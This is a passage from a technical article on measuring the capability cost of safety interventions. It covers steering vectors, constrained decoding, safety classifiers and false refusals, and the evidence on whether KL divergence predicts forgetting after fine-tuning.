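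The effect of one trait on another often depended on which was steered. On the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these opposite effects. Measures of this kind explained at most 23 percent of the variation.

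Ong and colleagues instead forecast each effect as

predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i. The matrix W maps a shift at the steered layer to an estimated shift a few layers later, and rⱼ is a direction used to detect behaviour j at that later layer. Fitting W and rⱼ took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring all the effects took about 128,000 steered ones. For the 10 percent of side effects with the largest predictions, the predicted sign was correct 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

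The forecast was less accurate about the size of side effects. The largest ones were easier to identify from how strongly each behaviour had responded to other vectors. The scores are judgments of behaviour, and nobody has shown that the method works for benchmark accuracy. An engineer could test this by replacing rⱼ with a direction that detects correct answers.

### Reducing the cost

In *Steering without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues proposed adjusting the model's weights before applying a steering vector, to keep the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered model small on harmless prompts. The training doesn't limit the vector's effect on harmful prompts. The method comes close to directly imposing a divergence budget on the prompts where an alignment tax would appear. But it loses the convenience of leaving the weights unchanged, so a developer should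 also test the retrained model with the vector off.

Conditional steering applies the vector only where a test detects a need for it. The test can examine the whole prompt or, as in the target and mirror methods, each token. If a vector lowers accuracy by 10 points when active, and a classifier wrongly activates it on 2 percent of harmless prompts, the average loss on harmless prompts is 0.2 points. Average KL on those prompts falls by the same factor of 50, but users whose prompts trigger the vector still get the full loss. Training the model to keep its KL small under steering would help in those cases.

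Another option is to edit the vector itself. Li and Kasneci learn which component of the vector weakens the model's refusals and remove it, while limiting changes in the intended behaviour and in false refusals.

### KL beside benchmark loss

None of the steering studies discussed here reports KL divergence alongside benchmark loss. SteerScope's 15 metrics include no divergence, and *SteerCheck* held KL equal but did not measure capability. When Li and colleagues selected a refusal direction for a separate analysis, they rejected any candidate whose removal gave an average KL of 0.1 or more on harmless prompts. But they don't report the KL of the steering vectors whose MMLU scores they list.

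Herbster and colleagues come closest. They report cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the unsteered model gives to the steered model's tokens. The two quantities are related by

KL(steered || reference) = cross-entropy − entropy of the steered model

where entropy is the average negative log-probability that the steered model gives to its own tokens. Leaving out the entropy can reverse a comparison. In the running example, the reference model's own answers have a cross-entropy of 0.325 nats. A steered model that never refuses has a cross-entropy of 0.105 nats, which is lower, although its KL divergence has risen from zero to 0.105.

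Their cross-entropy also covers only the first 50 tokens of answers about honesty and compassion, and the unsteered model that scores them has a benevolent system prompt in place of the hostile one. The cross-entropy therefore measures how close steering brings the model to the desired behaviour, not how far the vector moves the model on exam questions. To measure that, they would need to compare the probabilities of the four answer letters on the MMLU questions with and without the vector.

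## Measuring the cost of output constraints and filters

The smallest divergence an output constraint can cause depends only on the total probability that the reference model gives to the allowed outputs, whereas an engineer has to measure the divergence that a steering vector causes.

### The price of forbidding outputs

Suppose a rule allows some answers to a prompt and forbids the rest. Let C be the total probability that the reference model gives to the allowed answers. Conditioning enforces the rule by setting the forbidden answers to zero and dividing the others by C, so that they sum to one:

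conditioned(y) = ref(y) / C, for every allowed y

In practice, this means drawing answers from the reference model until one passes, which takes 1/C draws on average. Every allowed answer becomes 1/C times as likely as before. The log-ratio is therefore the same for all of them, and so is its average:

KL(conditioned || ref) = −ln C

| Share of outputs forbidden | Reverse KL (nats) | Average draws |
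|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 100 |

The 90 percent row matches the running example, where a filter blocks every answer and leaves only refusals. No other way of enforcing the rule has a smaller divergence. For any distribution π that produces only allowed answers,

KL(π || ref) = KL(π || conditioned) − ln C

and the first term on the right is never negative.

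Forward KL is infinite in every row, as it was when a filter blocked the answer outright. A rule that removes a one-in-a-billion typing error has the same forward KL as one that removes everything except refusals. Reverse KL stays finite because the steered model never produces a forbidden answer.

Conditioning also limits the loss of accuracy much more tightly than KL alone does. No answer becomes more than 1/C times as likely, so the earlier cap on probability ratios applies with M = 1/C. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each question correctly and the rule forbids 1 percent of its outputs on each, accuracy can't fall below 89.9 percent, even if every forbidden output was right. The KL bound would allow accuracy to fall to 85.5 percent.

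An average over prompts can hide a larger loss on some prompts. A rule that forbids 63 percent of outputs on one prompt in a hundred, and nothing elsewhere, also averages 0.01 nats. On those prompts, accuracy could fall from 90 to 73 percent.

### Masking one token at a time

Redrawing whole answers is too slow when C is small. Software for structured output instead uses constrained decoding, which masks (sets to zero) any token after which no allowed answer is possible. If Z_t is the total probability of the unmasked tokens at step t before rescaling, then

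masked(y) = ref(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …)

and the reverse KL is the sum of −ln Z_t over the steps, averaged over the masked outputs. An engineer can log this sum during generation.

Masking and conditioning generally give different distributions. Suppose the first token is a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. A valid ending follows a with probability 0.01 and b with probability 1. The probability of a valid output is then C = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109.

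| | Reference model | Conditioning | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then a valid ending | 0.9% | 8% | 90% |
| b, then a valid ending | 10% | 92% | 10% |
| Invalid output | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid ending, so the software masks neither, and the model chooses *a* 90 percent of the time. After *a*, masking forces an ending that the model would otherwise choose 1 percent of the time, which adds 4.6 nats of divergence from the unconstrained model. The average divergence is 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.1 nats. Any method that enforces the rule must diverge by at least 2.2 nats, and masking adds the other 1.9. If *b* is the right answer, accuracy is 92 percent with conditioning and 10 percent with masking.

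Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed the same effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar (a set of rules defining the valid strings) that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, the output ended in 1 only 30 percent of the time, because the model often started with 0, which left 00000 as the only valid string. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works through the same grammar with a model that assigns all strings equal probability. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, whereas conditioning gives it 1/17.

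Masking never makes a valid answer less likely than it was under the reference model, because every Z_t is at most one. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva et al., 2026) uses this to prove that masking can't lower accuracy if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the mask allows the correct answer. The example is consistent with the proof, since b with a valid ending has a probability of 10 percent before and after masking, and the other valid output rises from 0.9 percent to 90 percent. The proof counts every invalid output as wrong, so it doesn't cover cases where a user could have read the correct answer from an invalid output.

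### Grammar-aligned decoding

Sampling correctly from the conditioned distribution one token at a time requires the probability that the reference model, continuing freely after each candidate token, would finish with a valid output. Park and colleagues call this probability the expected future grammaticality. The correct procedure multiplies each next-token probability by it before rescaling. In the example, token a gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and token b gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the model chooses token a about 8 percent of the time. Ordinary masking replaces the expected future grammaticality with 1 whenever any valid ending exists.

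Computing the exact probability that a prefix leads to a valid ending is intractable for a real model, because it means adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. ASAp, an algorithm by Park and colleagues, estimates this probability by sampling repeatedly. The first draw uses ordinary masking. The algorithm records how much probability it masked at each step and uses this to lower its estimates for the next draw. In the example, a single draw that starts with "a" shows that only 1 percent of the probability after "a" leads to a valid ending, so the next draw has the correct odds. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values.

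ASAp can converge slowly. Tests of ASAp with Mistral-7B covered 30 program-writing problems and 6 sentence-parsing problems, with 2,000 samples for each. On some problems, the divergence had barely fallen after all 2,000 samples. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12, but on another ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same set of problems. Bringing the output distribution closer to the reference model's improves answers only if the reference model is good at the task.

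Later papers look for faster corrections. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the bias persists when a system speeds up generation by drafting several tokens at once and then checking them, and computes an exact correction for simple classes of grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to suit the grammar, which raised scores under masking by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes. This training changes the weights, so it causes its own divergence from the original model.

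### Whether formats hurt reasoning

Most output constraints enforce a format such as JSON, in which software reads the answer from a named field. In principle a format affects only presentation. But Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found large losses on reasoning tasks. These are their scores on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark:

| Model | Free text | Told to use JSON | Told to use JSON with specified fields |
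|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

These losses come from instructions in the prompt, with no masking. Broken formatting may explain much of Claude's drop, since 60 percent of its JSON answers had parsing errors. GPT-3.5 had almost no parsing errors and still lost 27 points.

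Tam and colleagues also tested "JSON mode", a setting that makes a provider's system return valid JSON. On Last Letter, a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better, perhaps because it narrows the choice of answers. Strict enforcement can also do better than instructions. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini scored 87.2 percent with JSON instructions and 91.7 percent when the system enforced the specified fields, compared with 94.6 percent in free text.

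Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation. The main objection was that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or any fields. With rewritten prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforced structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks:

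| Task | Unstructured | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77 | 78 |
| Last Letter | 73 | 77 |
| Shuffled Objects (tracking swaps) | 41 | 44 |

These gains are small. Last Letter has only 150 test questions, so four points is six questions. The more useful result is that the choice of grader mattered far more than the choice of format. When Kurt rescored one set of free-text answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded, the score was 35 percent with a strict text pattern, 57 percent with their language-model grader, and 61 percent with a more flexible pattern.

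*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) ran the same three tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with four masking programs. None of the programs scored below the unconstrained model. On GSM8K, accuracy was 80.1 percent without masking and between 81.6 and 83.8 percent with it. Guidance, the program whose developers released the benchmark, scored highest on all three tasks.

They also describe two ways a mask can do harm. Software may implement a format incorrectly and forbid valid outputs. The llama.cpp engine did this in 18 of the 45 categories in a standard test suite, and Guidance did it in 7. A mask can also lead the model into an error. If the model starts to write "89,000" and the mask forbids the comma, it may write "890000" instead of "89000".

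Speed varied even more than accuracy. Guidance took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with about 16 for the unconstrained model, because it doesn't need to run the model for text that the format already determines. Two other programs took roughly two to three times as long as the unconstrained model. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports slowdowns of 3.6 to 8.2 times on GSM8K with small models.

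### Formats that leave no room for working

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) explains why some constraints must reduce capability. If a grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in one step. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so under standard assumptions in complexity theory, it can't solve some problems this way, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a large network. With enough intermediate steps, such a model can in principle do any computation that takes a polynomial number of steps.

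Their remedy is to let the model reason in free text and to apply the grammar only to the final answer. This improved accuracy by up to 10 points on two symbolic reasoning benchmarks. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, in which a trigger token switches the mask on.

KL divergence can reveal this problem before anyone runs a benchmark. Suppose an unconstrained model replies to a hard question with a bare "yes" or "no" once in a million times. Forcing it to reply that way gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. If the model nearly always works through the problem and then ends with "yes" or "no", requiring only that the last word be one of the two gives a divergence of almost zero. A large divergence (−ln C) on benchmark prompts therefore suggests that the constraint may be stopping the model from working through the problem.

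If the reference model's prompt already asks for a bare answer, bare answers are likely and the mask adds few nats, even though the prompt has already stopped the model from showing its working. To measure the full effect of a format, an engineer has to compare the constrained model with the same model given a prompt that allows free-text answers.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) makes both comparisons. It tests ten models in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. The table gives the average change in accuracy relative to free text, in percentage points.

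| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

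For the six open-weight models (listed first in the table), requesting the format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it before any masking. Structured answers were usually shorter than free-text ones, and correct answers were most likely to become wrong where the length changed most. This suggests that requesting a format often cuts the model's reasoning short.

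The three newer closed models lost nothing when the prompt only requested a format, so the loss isn't inherent to structured output. But masking caused one severe failure, a 59-point drop in GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score when Lee and colleagues enforced XML. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. With enforced JSON, its scores stayed near the free-text baseline. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON but not the other formats.

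The open-weight models recovered most of the loss when they answered in free text and then reformatted the answer in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in 2, while token use roughly doubled. Some scores exceeded the free-text baseline. The second call also includes the question, so the model may correct mistakes as well as reformat. If it does, the gain overstates how much of the loss came from formatting.

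Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about masking. They tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and kept the prompt and the required format the same with and without the mask. In one experiment on Last Letter, they also kept the reasoning the same and masked only the step that extracts the answer. Accuracy rose for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Most of the benefit came from building rules about the answer into the mask, such as that it must have exactly four letters. These rules added as much as 17.4 points. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped too, but it lowered one model's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

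The two papers disagree partly because they grade differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it breaks the required format, so a mask gets credit for each correct answer it makes readable. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from a badly formatted response, so the mask gets no such credit. In their tests, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 56 to 92 percent, but accuracy fell slightly. The strict score suits a developer whose software rejects invalid JSON, while the lenient score is better for checking whether the model still reasons as well. A valid format can contain a wrong answer, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns about this in small models.

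### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a filter that blocks prompts or answers it classifies as dangerous. Its drawbacks are that it also blocks some harmless requests, which causes some tasks to fail, and that it requires extra computation.

To measure false refusals, a developer runs the same harmless requests with the classifier on and off, and counts those that the system refuses only when the classifier is on. Ordinary user traffic is the best source of requests, because test sets of borderline questions exaggerate how often most people will see a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, used 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This figure includes all additional refusals, so someone would have to read the conversations to find out how many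 were mistakes.

Measuring rates this low requires large samples. If a classifier blocks none of 1,000 harmless requests, its true false-refusal rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

How much a classifier lowers task success depends on what the model would have done with the blocked requests. If the classifier blocks 2 percent of a benchmark's questions and the model would have answered 70 percent of those correctly, the score falls by 1.4 points. Long tasks are more likely to hit a false block. An agent that makes 50 model calls, each with an independent 0.38 percent chance of a false block, has a 17 percent chance of at least one. Real blocks probably aren't independent, because a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one may trigger the classifier repeatedly while most tasks never do. The developer should therefore measure completed tasks directly,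 with the classifier on and off.

The classifiers in the 2025 paper added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, which in Leike's terms is an alignment tax of that size even if every score stays the same. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less computation. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's activations, and the second is a group of classifiers that needs more computation than the probe. As an invented example, if the first stage uses 1 percent of the main model's computation and sends 5 percent of traffic to a second stage that uses 24 percent, the average overhead is 1 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.2 percent. The paper also reports refusal rates from each system's first week in production. This is a more realistic test than a fixed sample, but it makes systems harder to compare because traffic may differ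 from week to week.

### Nats and false refusals

The divergence a classifier causes is a poor measure of what users lose. Suppose a classifier always blocks the answers to 0.38 percent of harmless prompts and replaces them with a stock refusal. On each of those prompts, the reverse KL is −ln r, where r is the probability that the reference model would have written that exact refusal. If r is 0.1, the average over all harmless prompts is 0.009 nats. If the refusal has unusual wording and r is one in ten billion, the average is 0.09 nats, ten times as large, although the classifier blocks the same answers. If the replacement is an error code that the model can't produce, even reverse KL is infinite.

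Treating all refusals as one outcome removes the effect of their wording on the divergence. The divergence still depends on how often the reference model would have refused, and it doesn't distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones. The false-refusal rate does, and it can be calculated without access to probabilities, so it is the better measure of the capability lost to a filter.

KL is more useful for a mask that enforces a format. A count of refusals would have missed the 59-point loss when GPT-5.4-nano filled XML fields with placeholders, because the model wasn't refusing. An engineer with access to the token probabilities can log −ln Z at each step to see where the mask removes most of the model's probability, then check those steps for lost reasoning steps, blocked correct answers and forced endings.

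## Testing whether divergence predicts the loss

A developer can also test empirically whether divergence predicts capability loss by training many models, measuring K and the loss for each, and checking whether the points fall on one curve. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found such a curve, which is the strongest published evidence that K can predict loss. Later studies on other tasks found weaker relations. Nearly all of this work has studied forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns a new task, rather than safety interventions.

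### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a model a new task: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on a fixed set of written answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains it on answers it writes itself. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, in separate runs with dozens of settings. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the fall in scores on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier scores, while the SFT models lost much more, especially after training on mathematics.

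The team then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. Because this required thousands of training runs, they built a toy problem, ParityMNIST. A small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The team first trained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They then trained it further on digits alone and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

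They plotted this loss against several measures of change and fitted a quadratic curve to each plot. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the digits | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.55 |

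Runs with GRPO and with two arbitrary sets of SFT labels fell on the same curve of forgetting against forward KL. For the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. Overfitting is not a serious worry with so many toy runs and only three coefficients, but both R² values measure fit only on the runs used to determine the curve, not whether the same curve would hold for another task or model.

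A further experiment changed the divergence directly. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the original network gives label 0 a probability of 0.1 and all the even labels together 0.8. If the training data label every even digit 0, a network that learns them perfectly has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. The nearest distribution that is always correct keeps the even labels in their original proportions by dividing each probability by 0.8, so its reverse KL is only −ln 0.8 = 0.22 nats. When the team trained on labels drawn from this nearest distribution, SFT caused even less forgetting than GRPO. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the team chose the labels for their low divergence and forgetting fell as predicted.

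### Why on-policy training finds nearby solutions

On-policy training uses answers that the current model has just written. With a reward of 1 or 0, each step raises the probability of the correct answers in the sample. This moves the model toward its own current distribution restricted to correct answers. As with an output constraint, this target is the closest always-correct distribution to the current model in reverse KL. Repeating these steps moves the model through a series of nearby targets. SFT moves the model toward the distribution that produced the training answers, which may be far from the model's own.

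Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process ends at the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet one of these conditions, which concerns the shape of the set of distributions the model can represent. They also tested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. An on-policy method that used only right answers behaved like GRPO, and an offline method that used both kinds behaved like SFT.

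Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that GRPO forgot less because it used on-policy data. Removing its KL penalty barely changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Their Self-SFT results are harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory. Self-SFT has the starting model write answers, then fine-tunes it on the correct ones. For each prompt, those answers come from the always-correct distribution nearest the starting model, the same kind of target that worked well in ParityMNIST. Yet Self-SFT caused far more forgetting than GRPO and produced models far from the starting model in KL. Even with a well-chosen target, training on a limited sample of answers may not end near it. Having the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of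 the forgetting.

On-policy data are not sufficient to prevent the loss either. In on-policy self-distillation, a model given extra information, such as feedback on its answer, acts as the teacher for a copy without that information. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its accuracy on tool use fell from 48.9 percent before training to 9.9 percent at the end, whereas a model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the model's responses more than GRPO did, so the result fits an explanation based on divergence better than one based on the source of the data.

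### Retests on other tasks

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct retest. They trained two small models on IFEval (instruction following), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles), and estimated forward KL from 100 examples per run. In the table, "SFT" means training on answers from a much larger Llama model. The loss is the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks outside the training data.

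| Model and training task | Self-SFT: KL / loss | SFT: KL / loss | GRPO: KL / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
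| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and loss is 0.52. A straight-line fit therefore has an R² of 0.27, much lower than the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*. GRPO has the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row, as the theory predicts. But KL hardly helps to rank the two supervised methods by loss, since the one with the larger KL has the larger loss in only two of the six rows.

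Much of the scatter comes from pooling the training tasks. Within a single task, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though each figure is based on six runs. Supervised training produced at least 13 times as much divergence on Countdown as on the other tasks, yet the losses were similar, so the same divergence did not predict the same loss on Countdown as on MMLU. Longer answers may explain some of the extra divergence on Countdown, if the figures are totals per answer.

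Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked at models learning facts from documents. One collection, KUP, contains invented news about changes in the world, and the other, BioASQ, is biomedical. They computed the correlation between KL per token on the training documents and forgetting on two benchmarks:

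| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four BioASQ correlations are negative, meaning that models further from the original tended to forget less. But each of the eight correlations rests on six points, so it would have to exceed 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and none does. Training on BioASQ also generally caused less forgetting, which left less variation for KL to explain. The results are too noisy to refute *RL's Razor*, though they don't support it much either.

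The same team also added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on the documents. On KUP, Qwen's mathematics score fell from 49.9 percent before training to 24.5 percent without the penalty and 27.6 percent with it. Llama scored lower on instruction following with the penalty than without it. Penalizing divergence on the training documents therefore did not reliably protect other abilities.

### Reinforcement learning that forgets

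In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting. Luo and colleagues suspected that other studies reporting this result had used tasks that were too old or too narrow. A model may retain an ability more easily if it saw similar material in its original training. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks published in 2025, one after another: medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy on each task just after the model learned it and at the end of the sequence.

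| Model and method | Just after learning | At the end | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 11.6 |
| 2B, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8 | 42.3 | 6.5 |
| 4B, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| 4B, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| 4B, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |

GRPO clearly caused forgetting, although only about half as much as SFT. It also lowered scores on benchmarks outside the sequence, where the 4B model's average fell from 59.5 to 53.1 percent.

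In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty reduced forgetting by about 40 percent in both models but did not prevent it. The penalty also lowered accuracy just after learning, by 7.1 points in the 2B model and 0.7 in the 4B model. The 2B model had less to forget because it had learned less, and it finished with a lower score than it would have without the penalty, while the 4B model finished with a higher one. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and hinders learning, a stronger conclusion than their figures support.

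### Divergence on old prompts and new prompts

They attribute the penalty's weakness to measuring divergence on the wrong prompts. GRPO computes KL on the task the model is learning, but forgetting is a change in the model's answers to older tasks. The bound they prove, given earlier, uses forward KL on the old task's prompts. They argue that KL on the new task can substitute for this only when the two tasks are similar.

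The earlier approximation ½δᵀFδ also applies to a small change δ in the weights, with a separate Fisher matrix F for each set of prompts. For example, a model with two weights could have a diagonal Fisher matrix with entries 4 and 1 for the new task and another with entries 1 and 4 for the old task.

| Change in the weights | KL on new prompts | KL on old prompts |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.005 |
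| (0, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The two updates have the same KL on the new prompts, but one changes the model's answers to the old prompts 16 times as much as the other, measured in nats. If the two matrices were proportional, the ratio of KL on the old prompts to KL on the new prompts would be the same for every update, and KL on the new prompts would be a perfect substitute for KL on the old ones.

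This would explain why the correlations in Chen and colleagues' data are stronger within a single training task. The ratio of old-prompt to new-prompt KL may be fairly steady among runs that learn the same task but differ between tasks.

There is little direct evidence so far. Luo and colleagues measured old-task KL for two methods, GSPO and their own CPO, which discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. CPO had the lower old-task KL, and the 4B model finished at 67.3 percent with CPO and 55.9 percent with GSPO. This result fits the theory, but it covers only two methods, and a developer couldn't use it to estimate how many points a model would lose at a given old-task KL.

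"Similar tasks" may also be the wrong condition. Digits and clothing don't look alike, yet KL on digits predicted forgetting on clothing very well in ParityMNIST. This could be because one tiny network handles both tasks, which keeps the ratio between the two divergences steady. Similarity also doesn't predict the size of the loss in any simple way. When Wang and colleagues compared benchmarks by their distance from the training task, self-distillation mostly improved scores on the nearest and the furthest, and the largest losses were in between. A model's outputs on a very similar task may change a great deal while its score improves. Measuring KL on the benchmark's own questions is a safer way to set a budget because it requires no assumption about similarity.

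### A theory of forgetting in mixtures

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove when forgetting must occur in a simple model that Chen and colleagues had simulated. The model's output is a mixture of old behaviour, with weight β, and new behaviour, with weight 1 − β. In the simplest case, the two behaviours never produce the same output and the model already represents both correctly, so only β can change.

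SFT on new data alone minimizes the forward KL from the new behaviour to the mixture, which is

ln(1/(1 − β))

This is 0.69 nats at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. Training therefore removes the old behaviour entirely, even though the model represents it perfectly, because the data contain no examples of it. Mixing a fraction λ of old examples into the data moves the optimum to β = λ.

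For reinforcement learning, they assume a target distribution in which the old behaviour has weight α. Training then minimizes the reverse KL from the mixture to that target:

β ln(β/α) + (1 − β) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))

The minimum is at β = α, so the old behaviour survives. Learning the new behaviour could still distort the old one when the two overlap. For two normal distributions whose centres are δ standard deviations apart, the force pulling on an already correct old component shrinks roughly like exp(−δ²/8), which is 0.61 at δ = 2 and 0.011 at δ = 6.

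The comparison overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning, because the theory gives it a target that already includes the old behaviour and gives SFT data that don't. A reward for solving new problems doesn't specify how the model should handle old ones. The mixture also includes only outputs, so it can't distinguish KL on old prompts from KL on new ones. It does explain why adding old data can preserve the old behaviour when a penalty on new prompts doesn't.

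### From new tasks to safety interventions

For safety training, the "new task" is something like refusing dangerous requests, and the old tasks are everything else the model does. Prompts for the new task often differ greatly from prompts for the old ones, and the curve in *RL's Razor* uses divergence on the new task, so there is little reason to expect its coefficients to hold for safety training. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, but they treated safety as an ability that other training might damage, which is the reverse of an alignment tax.

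The finding about on-policy data may carry over better. In the safety experiments described earlier, having a model rewrite the training examples in its own words, which brings them closer to on-policy data, more than halved the loss of reasoning accuracy in one case. But when Padmanabhan and colleagues had models rewrite documents before learning from them, forgetting was often as bad as with the original documents, or worse. On KUP, Qwen 2.5 7B's instruction-following score fell from 80.7 to 65.8 percent with the original documents and to 63.9 percent with the rewritten ones.

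This evidence applies less directly to steering vectors and filters, because they involve no training on a new task. Experiments are needed to show whether a single curve relates KL to loss for these interventions as well as for fine-tuning.

### A held-out test

A developer can run that experiment on a single reference model:

1. Collect several kinds of intervention, such as GRPO, SFT, steering vectors and a format constraint, each at several strengths.
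2. For every run, measure the capability loss and the KL on the same benchmark questions. Measure KL on the intervention's own prompts too.
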